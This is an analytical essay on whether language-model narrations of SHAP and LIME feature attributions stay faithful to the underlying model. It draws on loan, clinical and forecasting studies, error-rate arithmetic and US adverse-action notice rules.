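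Goethals and colleagues want governments to agree on which method to use in which situation, with outside auditors to check compliance. Until then, they would require providers to disclose the method and its settings. Disclosure would reveal a switch from SHAP to LIME, but not repeated runs. Suppose the bank truthfully reported "SHAP, 100 background rows", and an auditor repeated the calculation and got a negative contribution for income. The auditor could not conclude that the bank had cheated, because one honest run in five gives a positive contribution. To detect that the bank had chosen among runs, the auditor would need a record of every run, or a random seed that the bank had committed to before it saw the application.

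## What is lost, added and changed when numbers become prose

A refused applicant usually sees only the narration, and whether it is true of the model depends on both layers.

### Four combinations

Suppose the bank uses its original loan model, in which income lowers the risk, and the table correctly gives income −5. Then suppose the bank has switched to the model that treats a higher income as a greater risk, but its software still produces the old table. In either case, the narrator may report the table's sign for income correctly or incorrectly.

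| | Faithful attribution (original model) | Unfaithful attribution (new model, old table) |
|---|---|---|
| Faithful narration | "Your income lowered your risk." True | "Your income lowered your risk." False |
| Unfaithful narration | "Your income raised your risk." False | "Your income raised your risk." True |

When both layers are unfaithful, the two errors about income cancel and the sentence is true. This is luck, because the narrator has no information about the new model. Two errors can also leave a sentence false. "Your debt lowered your risk" would contradict the old table, which gives debt +10, and would be wrong about the new model, which does not use debt.

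Because errors can cancel, a score for each layer is not enough to work out how much of the prose is true. Suppose 5% of the signs in a bank's narrations differ from the tables, and 20% of the signs in the tables are wrong about the model. A narrated sign is false if exactly one of the two errors affects it, so

$$\text{false signs} = e_N + e_A - 2e_{NA}$$

where *e_N* is the narrator's error rate, *e_A* is the attribution's error rate, and *e_NA* is the share of signs with both errors. If all the narrator's errors fall on entries that were already wrong, 5 + 20 − 10 = 15% of the narrated signs are false. If none do, 25% are false. Adding the two error rates gives the right answer only in the second case.

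Signs are also the easy case, because a sign has only two possible values, so two errors cancel. A rank or amount can be wrong in many ways, so two errors rarely cancel. The two layers also often use different units. For example, adding a narration score of 95% to an attribution error of 3 points of risk would be meaningless.

### What goes missing

Some information disappears before the narrator starts work, and some disappears in the writing.

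| What the reader loses | Where it usually disappears |
|---|---|
| The baseline | The prompt leaves it out |
| The spread across runs | The software passes on a single run |
| The less important features | The table stops after three or four |
| The name of the method | The prompt tells the narrator not to mention it |
| The gaps between contributions | The narrator has the numbers but writes only an order |

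Hwang and colleagues argue against reporting a single SHAP run "as if it were *the* explanation" and would report how the results vary across runs. They leave open how to explain that variation to people without technical training.

A narrative can omit the name of the attribution method by design. *NEURON*, the clinical system, predicts whether intensive-care patients with acute heart failure will die in hospital. Its prompt prohibits any mention of SHAP, attribution or "internal mechanics". A clinician who reads the result cannot tell that the listed factors are shares of the difference between the patient's prediction and an average prediction.

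Prose tends to rank factors, which hides near-ties. "The most important factor was your debt, followed by your income" fits contributions of +10 and +9.9 as well as +10 and +0.1. In the first case, another run could easily reverse the order.

Checking the narration against the table can make this worse. In one football example from *An Agentic Approach to Generating XAI-Narratives*, the words "slightly" and "minor" left it unclear whether a team's possession or its shots ranked higher, and the checker reported an error. In another version, Claude Sonnet 4.5 called possession the "second most impactful" factor and the shots the third. This made the order clear to the checker, but it stated the ranking more firmly regardless of how close the contributions were. The extractor must give every feature its own rank, so a narrator could score lower for calling two features about equally important.

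### What the narrator adds

A narrator often supplies reasons that are not in the table. For the loan applicant it might write, "Your debt of 30,000 raised your risk because people with large debts struggle to keep up their repayments." Only the first half of that sentence comes from the table. The table gives no evidence about why people default or why debt raises the model's risk estimate. The reason would sound just as plausible if the table were out of date and the model no longer used debt.

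The narrator can also add connections between features. "Your debt counted for more because your income is modest" describes an interaction, but in the original loan model each extra thousand of debt adds one point of risk at any income. A table with one number per feature cannot show whether features interact, so any causal link the narrator draws between them is a guess.

In medicine, a narrator may add diagnoses. The narrator in *NEURON* receives the patient's notes, entries from a medical terminology and a set of clinical thresholds along with the SHAP results. In its sample text, abnormal kidney measurements "suggest cardiorenal syndrome" and low blood oxygen is "likely due to pulmonary edema". Both may be correct, but they are claims about the patient, whereas the SHAP values describe only how the measurements moved the predicted risk. The sample text does not distinguish between the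 two. A smaller narrator, Gemma 3 4B, sometimes wrote that a patient was receiving the heart drugs dobutamine and dopamine when the patient was not.

Scores for rank, sign and value don't measure these added reasons. Ichmoukhamedov and colleagues call them assumptions and tried to use perplexity to measure how reasonable they were. Perplexity is high when a language model assigns a text low probability. In a first test, they rewrote 47 assumptions to be less reasonable, and perplexity rose for 42 of them. The measure worked less well on assumptions from whole narrations, and *An Agentic Approach* dropped it after a pilot gave uninformative results.

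### Good scores without an attribution

If narrators can supply reasons from general knowledge, their narrations might read well even without an attribution. *From XAI to Stories* tested this on forecasts of one household's weekly electricity use. Three language models explained the forecasts with SHAP values, LIME values or no attribution. Two language models then graded the explanations from 1 to 5.

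| Attribution supplied | Accuracy | Relevance to lay readers | Relevance to experts | Helpfulness | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP | 4.53 | 4.32 | 3.97 | 4.30 | 4.28 |
| LIME | 4.57 | 4.31 | 3.94 | 4.31 | 4.28 |
| None | 4.49 | 4.31 | 3.78 | 4.38 | 4.24 |

Only the differences in relevance to experts were larger than chance would explain. The choice of narrating model mattered far more, with averages ranging from 3.90 for Llama 3 8B to 4.66 for DeepSeek-R1.

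The graders judged accuracy by whether the text correctly represented the information in the prompt. Without an attribution to misreport, that information was the forecast, the input values and the model's past performance, so the score of 4.49 in this condition does not show that the narrators correctly guessed how the forecasting model worked. Similarly, the equal scores for SHAP and LIME do not show that their narrations gave the same reasons. The study covers only three weeks of electricity use, and common knowledge can explain much of that subject, so attributions may make more difference in specialised fields.

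The scores in *NEURON* follow a similar pattern. A language model rated the paper's narrations much higher than a plain text version of the SHAP results for helping clinicians make sense of a case (0.79 against 0.27 out of 1), but rated the two almost the same for faithfulness (0.76 against 0.75).

Over 30 runs of this system, the set of factors in the narrations hardly changed, for a stability score of 1.000, compared with 0.971 for the SHAP values. But the narrator received the same SHAP values every time; the researchers resampled them only for the plain text version and for scoring the narrations. The perfect score therefore shows that the narrator mentions the same factors when the attribution stays the same. It isn't evidence that the narrator filtered out noise in the attribution. The researchers leave testing the narrator with a changing attribution to future work.

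If a hospital stores one attribution and generates a new paragraph from it whenever a doctor asks, the doctor will keep seeing the same factors and may be misled into concluding that the explanation is reliable.

### Tables turned upside down

Ichmoukhamedov and colleagues also gave narrators deliberately wrong tables. In each of 60 tables, they reversed the order of the four features and the sign of every contribution, but left the feature values, averages and descriptions unchanged. A table could now imply that scoring five goals had reduced a football team's chance of winning the man-of-the-match award.

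They then compared the narrations with the original tables. A narrator that followed the inverted table would match the original signs only by mistake, about 4% of the time. The actual match rates over four repetitions were much higher.

| Narrator | Share of signs matching the original table |
|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 31% |
| GPT-4o | 29–31% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 24–27% |
| Mistral Large | 15–18% |

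The narrators seldom restored the original order, matching it for only 1% to 6% of features. Common sense may be a better guide to whether a factor helps or hurts than to which of two factors matters more. In the data on school students, the narrators most often changed the sign of the feature that counts the classes a student had already failed, and it is hard to explain why more failures would improve the chance of passing.

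If the original SHAP tables were right, the restored signs were true of the model, so two errors had cancelled out. But the narrators had replaced a surprising claim with a familiar one without detecting a fault in the attribution, and the same habit would do harm if the model really did behave surprisingly. Suppose the bank updated its model and the table correctly gave income +5. A narrator that associates higher income with lower risk might still write, wrongly, that income lowered the risk.

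The change makes the narration differ from the table and removes an odd statement that could have prompted the reader to ask a question. An applicant who reads "your high income raised your risk" may ask the bank to check its model or its explanation software, but has no reason to ask if the narration says that high income lowered the risk. Partial correction may be especially misleading, because if narrators mostly restore the signs that look most absurd, the false signs that remain will be the believable ones.

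An inverted sign can even remain in the narration without seeming odd, because the narrator supplies a reason for it. The researchers expected these reasons to be less plausible and therefore to have higher perplexity. Instead, perplexity fell for Llama 3 and Mistral Large and did not change consistently for the other two models. The narrations also remained almost as similar to human-written ones as before, so they would probably have passed a fluency check.

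### Surprising signs and newer narrators

The best evidence from newer models comes from unaltered SHAP tables. In 2026, Van den Bulck and colleagues explained unfavourable decisions for which some of the SHAP values were surprising. In the German credit data, no checking account, no known savings and a "critical" credit history each counted in the applicant's favour. GPT-4o mini never described these effects correctly, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-4.1 did so 80% to 94% of the time.

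In 86% of the sign errors across the four datasets, the narrator presented a favourable feature as a reason for the unfavourable decision. The two small narrators did this with between 51% and 59% of favourable features, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 did it with 3%. A stronger narrator therefore greatly reduces the problem, at least on ordinary tables. The 3% is not directly comparable with the inverted-table results, because most favourable features in ordinary tables are not absurd.

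Sometimes the language model's learned associations seem to override the attribution table. In data on employees in Saudi Arabia, one to five years of experience always counted in the employee's favour, but GPT-4o mini described it as counting against them in 37 of 39 cases. Its text linked longer experience with stability and commitment.

In other cases, the narrator has to explain a bad outcome when every feature in the table points towards a good one. For a third of the students whom the researchers treated as needing remedial classes, all three features pointed towards passing. Ministral 14B and Mistral Large described some of these strengths as risks, telling students who had never failed a class that they had "faced challenges in the past".

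The baseline and the short list probably contributed to this. The cut-off for remedial classes was a 10% risk of failing, which 100 of the 130 students in the test data exceeded. A student could therefore be at lower risk than most and still be above the cut-off. SHAP measures contributions from an average prediction, so the largest ones for such a student may all be favourable. But the narrator had to explain the decision, and its prompt included neither the baseline nor the remaining contributions.

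Editing for style can bring the same errors back. *An Agentic Approach* tested an extra language model that suggested ways to make the narrations more coherent. Its suggestions sometimes reversed a feature's effect to match common sense, or grouped similar features out of ranked order. With Claude Sonnet 4.5 in every role, 9 of 100 narrations had errors after two rounds of revision without these suggestions, and 28 did with them.

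Checking the text against the table usually corrects a reversed sign. If the table itself is wrong, the correction makes a true sentence false, as it would for the signs that narrators restored in the inverted tables. But it also returns the odd claim to the text, where a reader can question it. Checking against the table is still the better policy, since a narrator without access to the model cannot know which surprising signs are errors.

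### A credit case with problems in both layers

In August 2026, Pratama and Tseng published an audit of both the attribution and the narration in a credit-risk system. The system uses an ensemble of five predictive models trained on a public dataset of loan applications. It explains each prediction with SHAP and LIME, merges the two attributions and passes the top four features to a narrator.

SHAP and LIME shared eight of their top ten features. Of the 28 pairs these features form, the two methods ranked 20 in the same order and 8 in the opposite order. This gives a rank correlation (Kendall's τ) of (20 − 8) / 28 = 0.43, which is too low to rule out chance with so few features. LIME's top feature, owning a home, ranked eleventh in SHAP.

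The system rescales both sets of scores to run from 0 to 1 and averages them. This can produce a ranking that neither method gave, as in this invented example.

| Feature | SHAP, rescaled | LIME, rescaled | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 1.0 | 0.0 | 0.5 |
| Debt | 0.0 | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| Loan amount | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 |

Loan amount comes first in the merged ranking, although SHAP and LIME both put it second. A narrator faithful to that ranking would call it the most important factor. If the SHAP scores are shares of a gap and the LIME scores are slopes, their average measures neither. Pratama and Tseng conclude that such a ranking is "not the consensus of anything", and suggest merging the lists of features without averaging their scores.

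The cut to four features removes more, since the top four carried on average 72.3% of an applicant's total attribution, ignoring signs, and the narrator never received the rest. A short list can also hide what a feature reflects. The lender's own loan grade ranked second by SHAP, while a record of past default ranked sixteenth out of 17. Pratama and Tseng think this is because the grade already reflects past defaults. They write that a narration that named the grade but left out the defaults might be "accurate about the model and still misleading about the decision".

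They then audited the narration for one applicant, a 34-year-old tenant with an income of $92,000 who wanted to borrow the same amount for a business venture. The ensemble gave a 94% risk of default.

| Factor | Merged attribution | Effect on risk in the narration |
|---|---|---|
| Loan amount | +0.330 | not mentioned |
| Renting a home | positive | raised it |
| Venture purpose | −0.072 | raised it |
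| Income | −0.057 | raised it |
| Age | −0.009 | raised it |

The narration reverses three signs and leaves out the largest contribution, age. The prompt included age in the applicant's profile but not among the four features given as reasons.

Pratama and Tseng suggest that the narrator's prior beliefs about credit overrode the attribution. That explanation fits the venture loan, which sounds risky, but not the income, since most people would expect a good income to reduce risk. The pattern that Van den Bulck and colleagues found fits better. The narrator had been given the high predicted risk and presented every factor it mentioned as a reason for it.

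Pratama and Tseng propose three automatic checks that would have stopped this text: every factor named must be among those supplied, its direction must match the attribution, and the largest contribution must appear. A narration that passed all three would still repeat the merged ranking. Their comparison of SHAP with LIME does not test this applicant's attribution against the ensemble either, so whether income raised or lowered the predicted risk remains unknown. The narration was unfaithful to the table but could still have been right about income's effect in the model.

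One case cannot show how often such errors occur, as the paper acknowledges. The narrator, Microsoft's phi-2, has only 2.7 billion parameters and is far weaker than the best current narrators.

The paper's figure for "sign stability" needs more caution because it compares different people, whose signs ought to differ. Among 100 applicants, income had its more common sign for only 53%. Pratama and Tseng compare this to a coin flip and treat it as a reason to distrust the direction in any one case. But in the original loan model, income lowers the risk of everyone who earns more than the average and raises the risk of everyone who earns less. If half the applicants were on each side, the figure would be 50% even if every attribution were exact. Measuring whether a sign is reliable requires repeated runs for the same applicant, as in the experiments by Hwang and colleagues.

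## Whether a faithful narration of an unfaithful attribution misleads

The narration in the credit audit contradicted its table, so a reader can find the error by comparing the two. The paragraph from the bank's outdated software matches its table on every point, so the same comparison finds no error. An applicant who believes that paragraph might pay off debt to lower a risk that no longer depends on debt.

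A narration misleads if it leaves its reader with a belief about the model that is false, or that the reader has no good grounds for. The argument that a faithful narration of an unfaithful attribution does this has four premises:

1. Readers take the narration as an account of the model, not of a table.
2. The narration asserts what is in the table without the qualifications the table needs.
3. On the point asserted, the table is wrong about the model or leaves the matter open.
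4. The reader has no other sign of this.

If all four conditions hold, the reader forms a false or unwarranted belief even though every sentence in the narration matches the table. None of the conditions holds for every reader and every table.

### "SHAP assigns 10 points to debt"

A narrator could avoid making claims about the model by writing "SHAP assigns 10 points to debt". That sentence would remain true even after the bank changed models, because it only reports the result of a calculation.

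Published prompts, such as those of *NEURON* and Van den Bulck and colleagues, often rule out wording like "SHAP assigns 10 points to debt." That wording would not help most applicants anyway. Someone who asks why the bank refused a loan will take it to mean that debt was the reason. To read it as a statement about a calculation, the applicant would have to know what SHAP is and that its output can differ from what the model does.

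Specialists make the same unwarranted inference. *AttributionLab* (2023) describes how early researchers judged image attributions by whether they looked right to a person. If a method highlighted an object, a researcher might conclude that the network used it, even if the network relied on something else. The paper calls this confirmation bias. Many of the business researchers whose papers Wang and colleagues reviewed went further and treated SHAP and LIME results as facts about the outside world. There is little direct evidence about how loan applicants read such letters, but they are probably no more careful than researchers.

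### Charts leave things out too

A bar chart of SHAP values usually comes from a single run and doesn't explain the choice of baseline. If these omissions make a written narration misleading, they should make the chart misleading too. *Explaining the Road Not Taken* (2021) cites earlier work by the same research group in which heatmaps, another visual explanation, made people worse at making sense of a model.

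This is a fair objection to blaming prose alone, but it doesn't make the prose any less misleading. A narration can also mislead applicants whom a chart would not. An applicant who cannot understand a chart learns nothing false from it, but can understand a narration and is unlikely to know which qualifications are missing.

### Numbers that are true by definition

A defender of SHAP can argue that a correctly computed table of SHAP values cannot be wrong, because a SHAP value is defined as the output of the Shapley formula for a given model and baseline.

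The definition justifies a sentence only if the sentence claims no more than the definition does. In the home and guarantor example, it justifies reporting a contribution of 0 but not saying "your home made no difference", which a narrator told to write plainly for a lay reader is likely to say. It does not justify the figures in the outdated loan table, because the formula requires the model in use and the software analysed a different one.

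With other tables, it is less clear whether the narration misleads. With random samples of 100 borrowers, the sign of income's contribution was wrong in about one run in five. Suppose two applicants with identical finances receive letters based on different runs, and the first letter is right about income relative to all the bank's borrowers while the second is wrong. The first applicant's belief about income is still poorly grounded, because a different random seed could have produced the opposite sentence.

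The defence succeeds for many narrations. With the original loan model and its own table, "your debt raised your risk compared with the average applicant" is true of the model. The argument therefore applies only to sentences that match the table but are false of the model, and there is little evidence of how common these are in systems that companies use.

### Experts and disclaimers

Some readers, such as a data scientist at the bank, can run the new model with a lower debt and see that the risk does not change. The argument fails for these readers if they think to check.

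Expertise without access to the model is much less useful. Feustel, Rach and colleagues, in *Evaluating the Reliability of Large Language Model-Generated Explanations in Dialogue-Based XAI*, asked 20 people to compare template answers with a language model's answers to questions about loan and diabetes predictions. The raters found the language model's answers more coherent, plausible and useful. Experts rated them less factually correct than the template answers, while laypeople rated them more factually correct.

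The experts may have noticed errors that the laypeople missed, but they hardly agreed with each other on which answers were correct. Even among the three most consistent raters in each group, agreement about factual correctness was 0.018 for experts and 0.036 for laypeople, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance.

The instructions also told raters to use only the information supplied, which included the original explanation, and to count anything beyond it as incorrect. This tests narration faithfulness, so an expert who followed the instructions perfectly would approve the paragraph from the outdated loan table.

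A general disclaimer has the same weakness. "This text was written by AI and may contain mistakes" suggests that the prose may not match its source. A careful applicant who asked for the table would find that the paragraph matched it exactly, and would probably trust the paragraph more. The disclaimer would help only if it warned that the attribution itself might be unfaithful to the model, which is the qualification the narration lacked.

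The argument therefore applies best to a lay reader who receives an ordinary narration, cannot run the model and finds the false reason believable. Most refused applicants are in this position, unless their letter gives a reason strange enough to make them suspicious.

### Forecasts from corrupted inputs

The closest experiment to this situation used language models as readers. In May 2026, Lukassen and colleagues tested whether narrations help with five tasks, using a model that forecasts one French household's weekly electricity consumption. Its inputs are the previous seven weeks' consumption, the week of the year and the number of public holidays. GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1 each wrote a narration of the SHAP values for 60 test weeks. The same two language models then made 2,730 judgments.

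The first four tasks produced no detectable gain in accuracy. In each row below, the judges worked with and without narrations.

| Task | Correct without narration | Correct with narration |
|---|---|---|
| Estimate the size of the forecast's error | 41.7% | 39.2% |
| The same, with a second group shown another week's narration | 45.0% | 47.9% (right week), 45.8% (wrong week) |
| Predict how the forecast changes when an input changes | 53.3% | 57.9% |
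| Estimate the error after studying five earlier weeks | 36.4% | 40.5% |

Narrations could still be useful despite the lack of a detectable gain. On the third task, which comes nearest to testing whether a reader understands the model, the results are compatible with anything from a slight loss to more than a doubling of the odds of a correct answer. The judges also already had the SHAP values in both conditions.

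The second task was a placebo test in which judges rated their confidence from 1 to 5. The average was 3.81 without a narration, 3.95 with the right one and 3.90 with one written for a different week. The difference between the two narrations could be due to chance. The wrong narration raised the judges' confidence about as much as the right one did, even though they had the correct SHAP values in front of them and could have noticed the mismatch.

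Lukassen and colleagues conclude that the presence of text raises confidence, whatever its content, but their evidence is weaker than that conclusion suggests. The increases are about a tenth of a point, and the increase for the wrong narration narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. In the first task, adding a narration to the same information raised confidence from 3.81 to 3.92, a difference well within chance.

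In the fifth task, the researchers corrupted the consumption figures for earlier weeks, making them too low in the cold season and too high in the warm season. They then ran the forecasting model and SHAP on the corrupted figures and had the narrators describe the results. The judges classified each forecast as reliable or unreliable. They recognised 30% of the corrupted cases as unreliable without a narration, but only 15% with one.

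Both layers were faithful here. SHAP correctly described how the model produced its forecasts from the corrupted inputs, and the narrations correctly described the SHAP values. The forecasts were bad because the inputs were false and outside the range of the model's training data. The judges were wrong about the accuracy of a forecast, whereas the argument concerns mistakes about how a model works.

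The experiment does support the premise that readers have no other sign of a fault. The narrators explained the forecasts without remarking that a winter week with very low consumption was odd, even though their background knowledge includes the fact that people use more electricity in winter.

The drop from 30% to 15% could mean that narrations hide the signs of a fault or that they make every forecast look better. The results for uncorrupted weeks help distinguish between these two explanations.

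| Input data | Judged reliable without narration | Judged reliable with narration |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.0% | 98.3% |
| Corrupted | 70.0% | 85.0% |

The judges approved more forecasts of both kinds when they had a narration. A standard measure of how well someone tells two groups apart is

$$d' = z(\text{corrupted cases flagged}) - z(\text{ordinary cases flagged})$$

where *z* converts a share into a position on the normal curve. It is about 1.12 without narrations (30% and 5% flagged) and 1.09 with them (15% and 1.7%). Only ten of the flags were on ordinary weeks, so these values are rough, but they suggest that the judges could tell good forecasts from bad ones about as well as before. They had become readier to approve.

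Narrations can still do harm that a simple count of mistakes would not reveal. Suppose 100 of 1,000 forecasts come from corrupted inputs. At these rates, judges without narrations would miss 70 of the bad forecasts and wrongly flag 45 good ones, making 115 mistakes. With narrations, they would miss 85 and wrongly flag 15, making 100 mistakes. The narrations would appear to help, even though judges would catch only 15 bad forecasts instead of 30.

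No people took part. Lukassen and colleagues conjecture that the effects could be larger in humans, who may be more easily swayed by fluent writing. Both judges are much less capable than current language models, which might be better at noticing an implausible winter.

### Tests with people

A direct test of the argument would need a model whose workings the researchers knew. They would write paragraphs of equal length, style and confidence, some based on a correct attribution and some on an incorrect one, and ask readers to predict how the model's output changes when an input changes. If readers of the paragraphs based on the incorrect attribution predicted wrongly but were as confident as the other readers, that would support the argument. No published study appears to have done this with human readers.

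Feustel and colleagues did the reverse, keeping the underlying explanation the same and changing the wording. Dinu, Bigham and Kolter (2020), in *Challenging common interpretability assumptions in feature attribution explanations*, came closer with a large experiment that used a "placebo explanation" as a control. Feature attributions helped people only marginally and in some cases led to worse decisions. But the participants did not read a language model's prose, so the result concerns attributions more than narrations.

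Other studies used pictures and varied the model or the attribution method. In *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations* (2020), participants acted as quality testers for a company selling software that identifies animals. They looked at photographs of dogs, the predicted breeds and attribution maps, then rated whether they would recommend the software. Some of the classifiers had deliberate faults. This design tests whether an attribution helps people detect a bad model, not whether a bad attribution gives them false beliefs about a good model.

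*What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand* (2021) gives some reason to doubt that the attribution's faithfulness matters much to readers. It compared how useful attribution methods were to people with how faithful they were on a removal test. The more faithful methods were not more useful, and in some results they were less useful. So perhaps readers lose little when a heatmap is less faithful.

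That inference is weaker for narrations, because "your debt raised your risk" states a conclusion, while a viewer may not know what to conclude from a coloured patch. Removal tests also have the problems described earlier, so a low score does not necessarily mean that a heatmap misrepresents the model.

### Error, lying and responsibility

A misled reader does not imply a dishonest writer. In the loan example, the same applicant could be misled in three ways:

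- The bank does not know that its explanation software is out of date. Its letter is false, but the bank has made an error.
- The bank finds out and keeps sending the letters. It now asserts something it believes to be false, which is a lie.
- The bank's software is up to date, but the bank compares the applicant with the average applicant so that it can avoid giving income as a reason for the refusal. Every sentence is true and the bank has made no error, but it has misled the applicant on purpose.

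The narrator is not lying in any of these cases, even if language models can lie. It has the table but no information about the model being explained, so it cannot check whether the table is right. It is at fault if it contradicts the table, invents a reason or drops a qualification it was given. If it does none of these, blaming it would only encourage narrations that replace surprising entries with familiar ones.

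The attribution method is also hard to blame, because SHAP returned the right values for the model and baseline that the bank chose. Its developers would share the blame if their software had a bug, or if they had promised that its values show what happens when an applicant changes a feature. Otherwise the failure lies in how the bank used SHAP.

This leaves the deployer, the organisation that uses the system. Here that is the bank, which chooses the model, the baseline, the number of runs and the narrator's prompt. The bank can also run the model to test a claim, which the applicant cannot do. If the model is too complicated for anyone to check every explanation, as a bank might argue, that is a reason not to send applicants unqualified explanations. The argument is stronger for a small lender that buys the whole system and has no access to the model. In that case the vendor should share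 responsibility, since it controls the evidence.

### The US rule on refusing credit

American law already requires lenders to explain credit refusals accurately. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act gives refused applicants a right to specific reasons, and Regulation B implements the act. According to *Comment for 1002.9*, part of the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's official interpretation of the regulation, the reasons must "accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored" by the lender. A lender that uses a scoring system must not leave out any factor that was a principal reason for the refusal.

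This is a requirement of end-to-end faithfulness, because the notice is compared with the lender's decision and not with an attribution table. A perfect score for narration faithfulness would be no defence, because a notice based on the outdated loan table would name debt as the main reason when the bank's new model does not consider debt.

In another respect, the rule requires less detail than a narration gives. A lender "need not describe how or why a factor adversely affected an applicant", so a notice may say "length of residence" without adding that the period was too short. Under the bank's new model, "income" would be an accurate reason, even though the narration from the old table, which says that income lowered the risk, would be false. Shorter reasons can be wrong in fewer ways, but "income" does not tell the applicant whether earning more would help.

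The rule also lets a lender choose the baseline for finding the principal reasons. The lender may compare the applicant's score on each factor with the average for all applicants or for those who scored at or slightly above the passing mark. Suppose the bank refuses anyone with a risk above 36%, and applicants at or just under that limit have an average income of 64 and an average debt of 28. The two comparisons then give different reasons under the original loan model.

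| | Compared with all applicants | Compared with applicants who barely passed |
|---|---|---|
| Income | −5 | −0.5 × (50 − 64) = +7 |
| Debt | +10 | 30 − 28 = +2 |
| Principal reason | debt | income |

The CFPB accepts both methods. A legally adequate notice could therefore name either factor, and the applicant would not learn which comparison the bank had made.

The CFPB once addressed attribution faithfulness more directly. In *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022), it noted that explanation methods applied after the fact only approximate a model, and that "creditors must still be able to validate the accuracy of those approximations". It warned that such validation might be impossible for some models, and it rejected the excuse that a lender did not understand its own methods.

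The CFPB withdrew the circular in May 2025, but the accuracy requirement was still in the official interpretation in August 2026. *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards* (2026), by the law firm Greenberg Traurig, says that the amendments to Regulation B that took effect in July 2026 concern other matters, mainly the definition of discrimination. *CFPB Issues AI Underwriting Guidance On Adverse Action Notices* (Liput, 2026) describes a new circular from May 2026 with a similar message, but this report is unconfirmed. Even without such guidance, a lender that cannot validate its attributions cannot know whether the reasons it takes from them are accurate.

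The official interpretation also covers notices that a third party sends to people who applied through it. The lender is not liable for the third party's violation if it supplied the necessary information accurately and on time and maintains reasonable procedures to prevent violations. If the third party used a language model to write the notices, and the model reversed a sign in a correct table, the lender might have a defence. It would not have one if it had supplied the outdated table, even if the model described that table faithfully.

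## What a narration would have to say about its own attribution

A lender that must give accurate reasons needs a narration that is true of its model, whatever the attribution table contains. End-to-end faithfulness can serve as the standard. It requires each claim to be true of the model or to carry the qualification that makes it true. For the original loan model, "your income raised your risk" meets this standard only with a qualification such as "compared with approved applicants", and a general disclaimer would not be enough.

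The standard covers only what a text claims, so a bank could meet it and still leave out something important. *How do I fool you?* (2019) shows that an explanation can match a model's outputs perfectly and still mislead users by replacing a feature they want the model to ignore with others that carry the same information. A bank therefore also needs a rule about what must appear, such as the American requirement to include every principal reason that came from a scoring system.

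### The loan narration rewritten

Suppose the bank compares the applicant with its current borrowers, whose income averages 48 and whose debt averages 20. Their average risk is 40 − 24 + 20 = 36, so SHAP divides a gap of 9 points into −1 for income and +10 for debt. With random samples of 100 borrowers, about one run in five gives income the wrong sign. The bank could then write:

> The model estimates a 45% risk that you will default on this loan, compared with an average of 36% for our current borrowers. The main reason for the difference is your debt of 30,000. If you owed 20,000, the average for our borrowers, your estimated risk would be 35%. Your income of 50,000 is close to their average of 48,000, and when the calculation was repeated, it sometimes slightly raised your estimated risk and sometimes slightly lowered it. Income still matters to the model, since a second method, which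 measures how much a typical difference between borrowers changes the estimate, ranks it above debt.

A narrator could not write this from the usual attribution table. Each added clause needs its own calculation.

| Clause | What the system must compute |
|---|---|
| "compared with an average of 36%" | The average prediction for the baseline, which SHAP already produces |
| "The main reason for the difference" | Several SHAP runs, with debt first in all of them |
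| "with that debt your estimated risk would be 35%" | One run of the loan model with debt set to 20 |
| "repeated calculations disagreed" | The sign of income's contribution in each SHAP run |
| "a second method … ranks it above debt" | A LIME run, and each feature's standard deviation to interpret the result |

The last sentence describes what LIME measures because "SHAP and LIME disagree" would mean nothing to most applicants.

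The sentence about repeated calculations is less satisfactory. If the bank makes five runs and states a direction only when all five agree, then in about 30% of letters it will correctly say that income lowered the risk, in about 70% it will state no direction, and in about one in 2,300 it will state the wrong direction. If it averages the five runs instead, it can always state a direction, but about 4% of the letters will be wrong. With 1,600 borrowers in a single run, the error rate falls below 0.1%. A bank should spend a few more minutes of computing to remove this doubt rather than report it.

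### Picking one attribution before answering

In *Explaining Machine Learning Models with Interactive Natural Language Conversations Using TalkToModel*, Slack, Krishna and colleagues (2022) try to find the best attribution instead of describing how several differ. TalkToModel lets users type questions about a predictive model. A language model translates each question into a command, and the system runs the command and puts the results into a template.

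When a question calls for an attribution, TalkToModel computes five: one with Kernel SHAP and four with LIME, each with a different setting for how quickly the weights shrink with distance. It then adds random noise to the features that each attribution ranks highest and measures how much the prediction changes. For the top *k* features, the average change is

$$\text{Fudge}(k) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\bigl|f(x) - f(x + \epsilon_n \odot m_k)\bigr|$$

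where *ε_n* is a draw of noise with a standard deviation of 0.05, *N* is 10,000, and *m_k* is a list with 1 for the top *k* features and 0 for the rest, so that only the top features receive noise. For a category such as housing, the system instead substitutes a random value from the dataset 30% of the time. The attribution's score is the sum of Fudge(1), Fudge(2) and so on, up to half the number of features. The highest score wins. If scores are within 0.01 of each other, TalkToModel chooses the attribution whose ranking is more stable under small changes to the input.

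This test compares the attribution with the model, so it can expose an attribution that ranks an unused feature first. But it ignores signs, so an attribution with every sign reversed would get the same score. A narrator could then tell the applicant that debt lowered the risk when it had raised it.

The result can also depend on units. The loan model has two features, so only the top-ranked one counts. SHAP ranks debt first, and LIME, measured per standard deviation, ranks income first. If the inputs are in thousands, the same noise changes the risk twice as much when added to debt as when added to income, so the rule selects SHAP. If the bank first rescales the inputs by their standard deviations, income has the larger effect (12.5 points per unit against 10) and the rule selects LIME, even though the model is the same. The rule selects whichever attribution best identifies sensitive features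 on the chosen scale, which may not be what the applicant asked about.

### Reporting a range

Hwang and colleagues would report the variation between runs. For each feature, their sample report gives the median contribution over five runs, the range of contributions, the range of ranks and the number of runs in which it ranked in the top three. They call features that reach the top three in at least four runs the "stable core" and describe that cut-off as illustrative, not validated.

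One option is for the narrator to name only the features in the stable core. For the applicant with a 94% predicted risk whose reasons kept changing, the core is empty, so the narration would contain no main reason. An American lender could not send the applicant a letter like that, because the law requires specific reasons. The lender would have to recompute the attribution with more background rows or a more exact method.

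Running time is a moderate obstacle. One run for 9,000 borrowers takes about 24 hours, so five runs would take about five days, or 48 seconds per borrower.

Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2020), in *Reliable Post hoc Explanations*, obtain a range from a single run. They treat the coefficients of the linear fit in LIME and Kernel SHAP as uncertain quantities and use the errors of the fit to calculate a credible interval, a range that should contain the coefficient with a stated probability. They also estimate how many more perturbed copies of the input the software needs for an interval of a given width:

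$$G = \frac{4s^2}{\bar{\pi}\,(W/z)^2} - S$$

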